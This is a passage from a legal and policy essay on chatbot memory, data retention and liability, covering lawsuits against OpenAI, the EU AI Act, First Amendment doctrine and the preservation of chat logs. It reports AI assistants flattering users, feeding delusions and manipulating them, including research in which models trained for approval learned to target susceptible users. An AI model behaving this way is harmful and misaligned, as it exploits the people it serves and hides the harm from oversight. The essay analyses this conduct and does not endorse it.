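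The timing makes the features even harder to separate. According to the petition, all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. That month, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering. A user whose condition worsened that spring may have encountered both changes. The chat logs could help, for instance if ChatGPT brought up an old confession just before a crisis, but OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-4o with memory turned on and off would help more.

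OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits at the time of a July 2026 hearing and could soon face 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The litigation could last for years.

### A design case before a jury

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about the design of their apps. It ordered them to pay $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who had used the apps since childhood. She blamed features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for her compulsive use and poor mental health.

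The companies could not be liable for what other people had posted, so the plaintiff's lawyers had to focus on how the apps worked. Meta argued that her problems came from her family life, but the jury found that the apps' design was a substantial factor in the harm. This suggests that other causes in a plaintiff's life don't necessarily defeat this kind of claim.

If a court follows *Bouck*, the plaintiff in a chatbot case can show the jury the chatbot's own words, and a transcript that encourages a teenager to die is more direct evidence than an endless feed. But it would be harder to blame the chatbot's design. Millions of people scroll through the same interface, whereas each conversation is different, so a company can argue that an appalling exchange was a rare failure and not the result of its design.

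The size of the award matters too. If 50 plaintiffs each won $6 million from OpenAI, the total would be $300 million, which would be costly, but a company of OpenAI's size could pay it without changing its product. States can apply far more pressure. Meta's settlement with nearly every state was 3,000 times the Los Angeles verdict. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle the states' claims.

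Courts have also limited who can sue, so a company that may have to compensate a user doesn't necessarily have to compensate a school that deals with the consequences. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' claims against Meta, Google, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

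### The states against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and violations of the state's consumer-protection act, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida's lawyers also describe how ChatGPT stores information from past conversations and learns from users' chats by default, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

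On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI then misled the public about the risks, including dangerous medical advice and support for delusions. Texas filed a similar suit that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

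These suits rely mainly on consumer-protection laws, though Nebraska also uses its law on age-appropriate online design, as Carolino (2026) notes in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*. Consumer-protection law gives a state an advantage over an injured family because an attorney general can usually seek penalties for a deceptive statement without proving that it caused a particular person's illness or death. Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict how minors use ChatGPT, as Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*.

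Press coverage of the eight suits does not mention memory as a defect. Arizona comes closest, alleging that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents, friends or the authorities. Much like Kentucky's claim against Character.AI, this allegation concerns how the assistant's manner leads users to disclose data. A court could order OpenAI to stop the behaviour without limiting what it stores.

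OpenAI responds that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It says teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. These figures are relevant to the claim that the product is addictive, but an average is weak evidence about the small number of teenagers who use it for hours.

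The states want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages. Such orders could protect people who have not been hurt yet, whereas compensating one family protects them only indirectly. Some states also ask for limits on self-improving AI, which have little to do with the conversations in their complaints.

### Europe's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. It covers subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause,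 significant harm.

A related ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, heavy debt can count as such a situation, but loneliness does not, since anyone can be lonely. An assistant that used the woman's card debts to push her into a harmful loan could fall under this ban. If it used only her loneliness after the separation, a regulator would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

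The company does not have to intend the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system can break the ban if it picked up manipulative techniques in training, for example because people's feedback rewarded them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues observed this in models they trained to win approval from simulated users.

Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, regulators can act before anyone is hurt, because likely harm is enough. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But they have to show both a flawed process, such as manipulation, and significant harm, whether actual or likely. Article 5 therefore doesn't ban an assistant from tricking a user into a loan she can afford, because the trick manipulates her without causing significant harm. It also doesn't ban sincerely but wrongly recommending a ruinous loan, which harms her without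 necessarily manipulating her.

The AI Act gives victims no separate right to compensation, so they need to rely on other laws. One is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, software, including AI, is a product, which settles in the EU a point that OpenAI has disputed in California. Makers are strictly liable for defects. A substantial change to an existing product can count as a new product, so a major model update could bring an older assistant under the directive.

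The directive also helps victims with evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true. The company can rebut these presumptions. For a family trying to show how a language model harmed someone over thousands of messages, these provisions could matter more than the rule that software is a product.

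But the directive covers only some losses, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. It does not cover a purely financial loss, such as the cost of a bad loan, or an invasion of privacy alone.

Companies may also argue that an assistant's answer is information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A victim could reply that an assistant differs from a newspaper because the defect lies in software that generates a new answer for each user. European courts have not yet chosen between these arguments.

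### Manipulation without a provable injury

Together, these rules work best when an assistant's influence leads to death, a diagnosed illness or a large financial loss. The table applies them to four cases, assuming that Section 230 does not protect the company.

| What the assistant does | American injury law | EU Product Liability Directive | AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages a delusion, and the user becomes seriously ill | Yes, if the plaintiff proves causation and a defect or negligence | Yes, if there is a defect and doctors recognize the illness | Yes, if it used a manipulative technique |
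| Uses a woman's exhaustion to sell her a loan she can't afford | Usually not as product liability; possibly as misrepresentation or an unfair practice | No | Yes, if the financial harm is significant |
| Flatters a user, who becomes slightly less satisfied with friends | Almost never | No | Probably not |
| Changes a user's beliefs to suit a hidden sponsor, with no harmful decision | Almost never | No | Probably not |

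American product liability usually excludes purely financial losses, so the woman with the loan would need a different claim. She might argue that the assistant misrepresented the loan, but everything it said about the interest rate could be true, and its promise that she would finally sleep is vague enough for a company to call it ordinary sales talk.

Of the effects in the table, researchers have measured the smaller ones best. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. No individual could prove that an assistant had caused such a change, because people's satisfaction with their friends varies by more than that for ordinary reasons. The researchers could detect it only by comparing large groups. A flattered user may also be content with the product and see no reason to complain.

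Suppose an assistant steers a million people into each spending $20 they would not otherwise have spent. The total is $20 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $20, and many would not know they had been steered. A class action could combine the claims if the company's terms don't require arbitration, but the plaintiffs would still need evidence that the assistant had influenced all of them in a similar way.

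State investigators can more easily find such a pattern because they can demand a company's internal records before they sue. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The states want records on OpenAI's advertising, ChatGPT's sycophancy, how the company keeps users engaged, and how it handles consumer and health data. If OpenAI has tested whether flattery or memory makes people stay longer or spend more, those tests could reveal an effect that no single user could prove.

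## Do data rules avoid the free-speech objections to output rules?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from limiting freedom of speech. Court rulings only partly support the argument that data rules are legally safer than output rules. Supporters of data rules often reason that a limit on storing chats leaves an assistant free to say anything. Judges have been more willing to let states limit how companies use data than to let them control what companies say. But in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a data rule because it singled out marketing.

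### Content-based and content-neutral laws

Courts review such a law in three steps, as Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. They first ask whether the law affects protected expression. If it does, they ask whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message. A ban on encouraging people to take out expensive loans would be content-based. A limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral because it applies equally to every message.

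Whether courts treat a data rule as content-based or content-neutral determines how hard it is to defend. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, so the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. Content-neutral laws pass far more often because they face intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that they serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

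Courts apply strict scrutiny even to a neutrally worded law if the state can't justify it without referring to the content of the speech. This is a problem for people who promote privacy rules as safety rules. If legislators limit an assistant's memory because they fear what it will say to users, the provider can argue that the law is really aimed at speech. The same limit is easier to defend if they adopt it because intimate records can reach people who shouldn't have them.

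A company can challenge a law as applied to its own product, or on its face, meaning for everyone. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a facial challenge usually succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. So a law that survives a facial challenge may still be unconstitutional when a state enforces it against a particular assistant.

### The case against output rules

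*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), published by the US think tank TechFreedom, is one of the fullest arguments that the First Amendment protects what assistants say. It begins with the user's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda by mail. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it overturned a bookseller's conviction over an obscene book. If booksellers were liable for every book on their shelves, they would stock fewer, and the public would have less to read.

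Barthold reasons that an AI company under similar pressure would make its assistant refuse more questions. This argument relies on the user's rights, so it doesn't matter whether a language model can have rights.

He also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's goals and build its guardrails. When Google's image generator produced images of Black Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google because they understood that the company could change the results.

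In *Same old playbook, new target*, the free-speech group FIRE appeals to the rights of both developers and users. It objects to New York bill S 5668, which would fine a chatbot provider when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply causes demonstrable harm. FIRE argues that the bill would let the state punish statements it considers false, and even true statements it considers harmful.

Rules against flattery raise the same problem. A Michigan bill, SB 760, would restrict chatbots for minors that prioritize validating a user's beliefs. Barthold doubts that a rule against agreeing too much with a teenager could survive strict scrutiny. Allowing lawsuits for damages instead of banning speech doesn't remove the constitutional issue either. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a soldier's father collect damages from protesters who had picketed near his son's funeral.

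These arguments don't protect everything an assistant might say. The First Amendment allows liability for fraud and defamation, within limits. Barthold accepts that states could ban false claims to hold a professional licence, and he is open to a ban on persuading minors to kill themselves. A narrow rule could therefore stop an assistant from lying about the interest rate to the woman in the loan example. Suggesting that she will finally sleep once the money arrives would be harder to ban, because it exploits her exhaustion without stating a clear falsehood.

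The right to receive information also applies poorly to some kinds of manipulation. Lamont wanted the propaganda and knew what it was, but participants in the experiment by Shen and colleagues asked for ordinary advice and didn't know that their assistant had a hidden aim. Barthold's argument depends on people weighing ideas for themselves, and hidden influence makes that harder. A law requiring providers to disclose hidden sponsors would respect that principle better than a law listing forbidden opinions.

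### Product design and speech

Supporters of output liability reply that they are regulating a product's design, not its message. Judge Conway gave this reply some support in an early ruling in *Garcia*, when she was not prepared to treat chatbot output as speech. Barthold answers that books and films are products too. He argues that if a product exists to produce speech, a legal "duty of care" for its maker becomes a duty to censor.

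The design argument is more convincing for some features than for others. An inspector could check without reading any conversations whether a chatbot verifies ages, sends notifications at midnight or turns memory on by default. Flattery and simulated affection exist mainly in the assistant's words, so a rule against them has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable replies.

Companies face a related difficulty with Section 230. To use that defence, a chatbot maker must argue that someone else provided the information, while its First Amendment defence is stronger if the answer is its own expression. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), warns that companies could lose both protections for AI-generated output. A court might decide that the company's model created the text, as in *Bouck*, but that no human choice made it the company's expression.

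Barthold concedes that states can regulate a chatbot's "data practices, cybersecurity, energy usage, whatever". But he argues that a state can't control what information goes into a model just by calling the use of that information conduct rather than speech. He cites a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink newspapers used. An AI company could similarly argue that it needs personal data to produce a personalized answer, as a newspaper needs ink to print.

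### Prescription records in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*

The Supreme Court considered a comparable argument in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies were tailoring their sales pitches using records of what individual doctors prescribed. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), Vermont required a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell those records or disclose them for marketing, and before drug makers could use them for marketing. The Court struck down the law 6–3.

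The majority applied heightened scrutiny because Vermont had singled out marketing, a kind of speech, and had disfavoured particular speakers while still letting others, such as researchers, use the records. The lawyer Robert Corn-Revere concluded in *Supreme Court Invalidates Vermont Law Limiting Data Mining* (2011) that the government may not restrict commercial speech for being too persuasive. Corn-Revere, who later joined the free-speech group FIRE, has an interest in a broad reading of the ruling, but his point is a serious one for data rules because many of their supporters want to limit personal data because they think it makes assistants more persuasive.

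*Sorrell* most threatens bans on using chats for advertising, such as those in Utah's mental-health chatbot law and the People-First Chatbot Bill. A provider could argue that the state lets it use a message about debt to answer the user and monitor safety, but not to advertise, and so disfavours marketing as Vermont did. An exception for users who consent might not save the ban, since Vermont's law had an exception for doctors who consented.

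The state could reasonably reply that a user's account of her separation is more intimate than a doctor's prescribing record, and that she shared it to get help. The *Sorrell* majority also indicated that a broader privacy law like HIPAA, which allows disclosure only in a few justified circumstances, would be a different case. A rule against all unrelated uses of chats may therefore be legally safer than a ban on using them for advertising alone, even though it restricts companies more. Maryland comes close to such a rule by requiring that data be necessary for the service a consumer requested.

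### California's Age-Appropriate Design Code

California's 2022 Design Code applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Companies had to report on whether a service's design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risks. The law also restricted profiling children by default, keeping data the service didn't need, and reusing data for new purposes. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect.

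In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked the reporting requirement but lifted a lower court's block on the data limits (Smith, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2024). The reporting requirement forced companies to give an opinion on a contested question. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a passage saying that every company writing a report had to consider whether children might see harmful material. The judges could not tell from the record whether the data limits violated the First Amendment, so they sent that question back to the lower court.

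The ruling also affects privacy law. At the time, 18 of 20 state privacy laws required companies to assess the risks of some data uses, according to Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024). Requiring companies to assess whether stored chats could leak is probably easier to defend than requiring them to assess whether an assistant's answers could upset a child.

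When the trial court reconsidered the data limits, it found the free-speech challenge to them unlikely to succeed but blocked them for being too vague, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in March 2026. The law barred uses of data that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and allowed some restricted practices if they served the "best interests of children". Smith found that companies couldn't know whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings would count as detrimental. This uncertainty was worse because harm to any single child could be enough to break the law.

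California had therefore given up one of the main advantages of data rules, which is that they don't need to define harm. The case also shows a drawback of Solove's proposal to base privacy protection on harm and risk, because such a law has to describe the harm clearly enough for companies to comply.

EPIC, which filed a brief in the case, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could remove the law's vague wording and keep its core limits. The phrase about children's best interests appears only in exceptions, and similar laws in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use the disputed terms.

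The legal blog Byte Back (2024) points out that NetChoice never challenged one of the Design Code's plainest data rules. The rule bars a company that collects information to estimate a child's age from using it for anything else or keeping it longer than the estimate requires. NetChoice may have had many reasons for not challenging this rule, but its choice suggests that it thought other provisions were better targets.

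A data rule limited to chatbots could be more vulnerable than the Design Code. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to the whole Code, partly because the Code could also cover services such as ride-sharing, ticketing and payment apps, whatever content they carried. A chatbot law would cover fewer activities that don't involve speech, so the same retention limit might be safer in a general privacy act.

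### Personalized feeds in *Meta v. Bonta*

Another California law, SB 976, restricts "addictive feeds", which select other users' posts and videos based on information about the viewer or their device. A company may not show such a feed to someone it knows is a minor without verifiable parental consent. Exceptions include many search results and content from creators the user has asked to see.

Meta, TikTok and Google argued that their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these videos interesting. The feeds rely on predictions, such as the probability that a user will like a post or finish a video. In August 2026 a federal trial judge refused to block the restrictions while the case continued (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Davila reasoned that a company showing someone cat videos has not decided that cats are good, and compared the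 feed to a mirror of the user's interests.

Davila treated content moderation differently because a company that removes hate speech is expressing a judgment about it. SB 976 leaves companies free to remove such speech. The companies also argued that the law violated minors' right to receive information, but Davila answered that minors could still search for the same videos.

Davila distinguished *Sorrell* on a point that matters for assistants. He accepted that information about an audience can make an expressive message more compelling, but he thought the feeds had no particular message to tailor. He therefore didn't have to decide whether a speaker may use such information to tailor one.

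The issue he left open arises when an assistant answers the woman with the loan question, since the assistant writes a new message itself and can use her past chats to shape it. SB 976 wouldn't cover that answer, because it isn't a post or video that other users made or shared.

A state could still try to extend Davila's mirror comparison by pointing out that when an assistant retrieves a user's mistaken belief from memory and endorses it, nobody at the company has decided that the belief is true. Barthold would reply that the First Amendment doesn't require a human to choose each statement. He relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected parade organizers who had let many groups march without editing their messages.

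The decision may not last. Davila noted that further evidence could show that the restrictions are unconstitutional, and the companies have appealed. He declined to suspend enforcement during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected NetChoice's facial challenge to the same feed restrictions because the group hadn't shown how they burdened companies' expression (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*). The court did block another provision of SB 976, which hid like counts from minors by default.

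### From most to least exposed

No US court appears to have decided whether a state may limit an assistant's memory or its use of chats for advertising, so the ordering below is a prediction based on cases about other products. It separates disclosures that express an opinion from purely factual ones because courts treat them differently.

| Provision, from most to least exposed | Reason |
|---|---|
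| Ban on harmful statements | Restricts speech because of its message, so it faces strict scrutiny unless it is confined to unprotected speech such as fraud |
| Mandatory warnings or reports that express an opinion | Force a company to state a view, as California's reports on harm to children did |
| Ban on personalized answers | Applies to every topic, but prevents users from getting lawful answers they want |
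| Ban on advertising use of chats | Singles out marketing, as Vermont did, but leaves the assistant's answers alone |
| Mandatory notice that the assistant is an AI | Requires a short factual statement that few people would dispute |
| Retention limit | Applies to every chat, whatever its subject, and requires no statement |

The two middle bans could be ranked in either order. *Sorrell* is a direct precedent against the advertising ban, while a ban on all personalized answers is arguably content-neutral. But advertising usually gets less protection than other speech, and the ban on personalized answers would take much more away from users. It would stop an adult from getting a travel plan based on her preferences, even if she asked for one. Requiring her consent would be easier to defend, and Davila's ruling gives states some support for stricter rules for minors.

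Factual notices also carry some risk. Courts give states more room to require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, especially in advertising. Barthold argues that this leniency shouldn't extend to ordinary chatbot conversations, and he considers an hourly reminder excessive. He regards a message telling users to take a break as the government's opinion, which would put it near the top of the table.

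Even a retention limit could face a free-speech challenge. Courts would almost certainly see a threat to free speech if a state ordered newspapers to destroy reporters' notes after 30 days. Chat logs differ because users supply them to receive a service and the provider doesn't collect them for publication. A legislature could make the limit easier to defend by letting users choose to keep their own chats, which would answer the objection that the state is taking away information they want. However, users could then also keep the memories that make an assistant flatter them.

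### Two rights in Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both freedom of expression and personal data, so European courts have to balance two rights. American courts, by contrast, usually treat privacy as an interest, and the government must prove that it is strong enough to justify restricting speech. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with free expression, including through exemptions for journalism, academic work, art and literature.

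In the *Google Spain* case (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can sometimes require a search engine to remove links from results for their name, even if the linked pages are lawful and accurate. An American law like this would face a serious First Amendment challenge. European regulators therefore have more room than American ones to limit both an assistant's data and its answers, but any limit must be proportionate. Requiring an assistant to delete chats about debt after a short period would probably be easier to justify than banning it from discussing loans.

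## Does keeping less data make an assistant harder to keep safe?

Sometimes it does. A provider needs records to notice that a user is getting worse over several weeks, and injured people need them to prove what an assistant said. But the crisis-detection duties legislators have written so far require fewer records than they seem to, and every record a provider keeps for safety can also leak or end up in court.

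### Looking for signs of a crisis

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. Operators must measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods" and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made.

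Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Public Act 26-15, 2026) sets similar duties from January 1, 2027 and adds imminent physical violence to the list of dangers. The chatbot must detect any expression "clearly indicating" such a risk and refer the user to help. If the user later says something similar, the next referral must follow clinical best practice.

A provider could do most of this without storing conversations. A program can check each message as it arrives, show the number of a crisis line and count the referral. That count is enough for California's annual report, which may not contain any personal information. Connecticut's rule on repeated warnings requires slightly more data if the user comes back in a new conversation, because the provider has to know it has already referred them. Storing the date of the referral would be enough, although even that reveals that the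 user may have been suicidal.

Providers may still decide to keep more data. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that detecting suicidal thoughts may lead operators to retain sensitive mental-health information, in tension with their privacy duties. Neither law defines "evidence-based methods", so a cautious company might store conversations to prove that its detector works.

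The conflict is greater when warning signs appear only over time. Suppose a man asks about his life insurance in one chat, about finding a new home for his dog a week later, and about sleeping pills the week after that. A program that reads each message separately might not flag any of them. Neither statute clearly requires a provider to connect the three chats, since both refer to what a user expresses. A jury in a negligence case might still expect the provider to have connected them, which it couldn't have done if it had deleted the first two.

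Such detectors also make mistakes. If 1,000 of a million users were at risk, a detector that recognized 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 incorrectly. Fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Showing a crisis line's number to someone flagged by mistake does little harm, but a lasting record that she may be suicidal could do a lot of harm if it reached an insurer or an employer.

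### Recognizing minors

SB 243 gives children extra protection, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the statute doesn't explain how an operator should find out. Data minimization could therefore weaken protection for children, because a company that collects no information about age may owe them less.

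Connecticut's law also applies if the operator "has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, this may require operators to consider contextual signals. A user who complains about a chemistry teacher and mentions turning 15 would presumably give the operator such a reason. An operator is also protected if it had reason to believe that the user was an adult, so it benefits from collecting evidence that users are adults.

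The user's age matters because Connecticut bans several manipulative techniques only when the user is a minor. An AI companion may not try to keep a minor talking by praising them excessively, acting hurt when they want to leave, or suggesting that they must buy something to continue the relationship.

A provider can estimate a user's age from their writing or check an identity document. Estimation uses chats the provider already has, but it means analysing everyone's conversations, and a longer history probably improves the estimate. It will also mistake some adults for teenagers and some teenagers for adults. Documents are more reliable, but adults have to hand them over too, and a breach could link a user's passport to their private conversations. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would require age verification and ban AI companions for minors. Public Knowledge opposes it because minors would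 lose educational and expressive uses, while companies would have little reason to make their products safer for everyone else.

Legislators could avoid some age checks by protecting all users equally. Connecticut requires operators to remind minors every hour, and adults every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the hourly interval could become the default in practice if operators choose to treat everyone alike. A ban on assistants acting hurt when a user leaves could also cover everyone, so that it needs no data about age. But it would then restrict what an assistant may say to adults, making it more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

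### The order to keep deleted chats

People who sue over an assistant's answers need a record of those answers. Sewell Seltzer's mother sued Character Technologies eight months after his death. If the company had deleted every chat after 30 days, his would have been gone by then unless someone had asked the company to keep them.

In one copyright case, deleting chats conflicted with preserving evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and sought ChatGPT's logs to show how often the assistant reproduced its articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would. Her *Order* of May 13, 2025 then required the company to preserve and segregate all the logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's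 request or a privacy law called for deletion.

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who in June refused to narrow the order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they use ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order did not affect business customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing their chats, as OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains. A court can only stop a company from deleting data that it stored.

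The general duty ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI says that the retained data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it. Those months overlap with the period in which the plaintiffs in San Francisco say ChatGPT harmed them, so chats that those users deleted may still exist only because a newspaper sued over copyright.

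The logs OpenAI later handed over came from a different set. Wang ordered it to produce 20 million anonymized chats from December 2022 to November 2024, a sample that excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI had offered to search for chats involving the newspapers instead. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had compared its users to people whose phones are tapped, but Stein replied that they had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

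Anonymizing the chats proved difficult. The *News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions Against OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at over a thousand per log. She called the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

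The two sides now disagree about what the sample proves. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The newspapers argue that the sample understates the problem, partly because OpenAI had deleted over a million of the selected chats and substituted others. They have asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. As of November, Stein had not decided the central question of whether training on the articles was fair use, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

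Deleted chats could also make it harder for a regulator to detect manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that a model can learn to manipulate only susceptible users. If these users delete their chats more often than others, perhaps out of embarrassment, a sample of the remaining chats would make the model look safer than it is.

### Handing over a stalker's chats

Unlike the newspapers, which wanted to know how often ChatGPT did something, a woman in San Francisco wanted her ex-boyfriend's conversations with it. She alleged that ChatGPT had fed his delusions and helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault, but he was found incompetent to stand trial, and a court later ordered his release.

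On April 13, 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a May 6 hearing and to give the woman's lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she had also asked that OpenAI warn any other potential victims it could identify from the logs.

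This is one of the strongest cases for keeping records, because the evidence of a threat to her was in someone else's account, where she couldn't have saved it herself. But the complaint suggests that records protect nobody unless the company acts on them. It alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee reviewed and restored it the next day, although the chats named people he was targeting.

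The man was not a party to the case, and the judge did not hear from him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) accepts that an emergency might justify such an order, but sees a serious free-speech problem in cutting someone off from a communications tool without hearing them. Only OpenAI was there to protect his privacy by objecting to handing over his chats, and it was also defending itself against the woman's claims.

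### The risks of keeping the records

Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, called the preservation order a genuine risk to privacy and a precedent for other lawsuits (Ars Technica, *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*). She also saw it as part of a wider problem, in which chatbots give companies another way to watch people who have little control over their own histories.

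Others think the danger in the copyright case was smaller than it sounded. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes a commentator who stressed that the newspapers wanted to analyse the chats, not publish them. That is a fair point about logs that have the names removed and are covered by a confidentiality order, but it does not reassure a person whose own chats are the subject of the case.

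Police may want the logs too. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, argues that the Stored Communications Act, a US law on electronic records, requires a warrant for a user's prompts and the model's responses. A warrant normally names a suspect. In a reverse search, police ask a company to identify everyone who typed a particular phrase. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm expects police to make such requests for chatbots. He argues that the act probably doesn't authorize them and that they probably violate the Constitution. If courts disagree, a log that a provider keeps to find people at risk of overdose could also help police find people who use drugs.

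A dedicated safety log is smaller than a full archive but more sensitive, because it gathers users' worst moments in one place. Staff have to read some of it to check the detector for mistakes, and a thief would not have to search for the damaging parts.

Monitoring may also discourage people from asking for help. Someone afraid of losing a job or custody of a child might not mention suicidal thoughts to an assistant that records conversations, and a detector can't respond to something the user never types. Researchers could measure this by telling one group that staff may read their chats and another that a program checks each message and stores nothing, then comparing how openly the two groups answer questions about depression.

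### Designs that reduce the conflict

Engineers and legislators have several ways to keep some of the safety benefits with less data. The table compares four of them in three situations from the cases above. It assumes that the provider keeps no other copies.

| Design | A crisis that builds over months | A family that sues eight months after a death | A woman threatened by another user |
|---|---|---|---|
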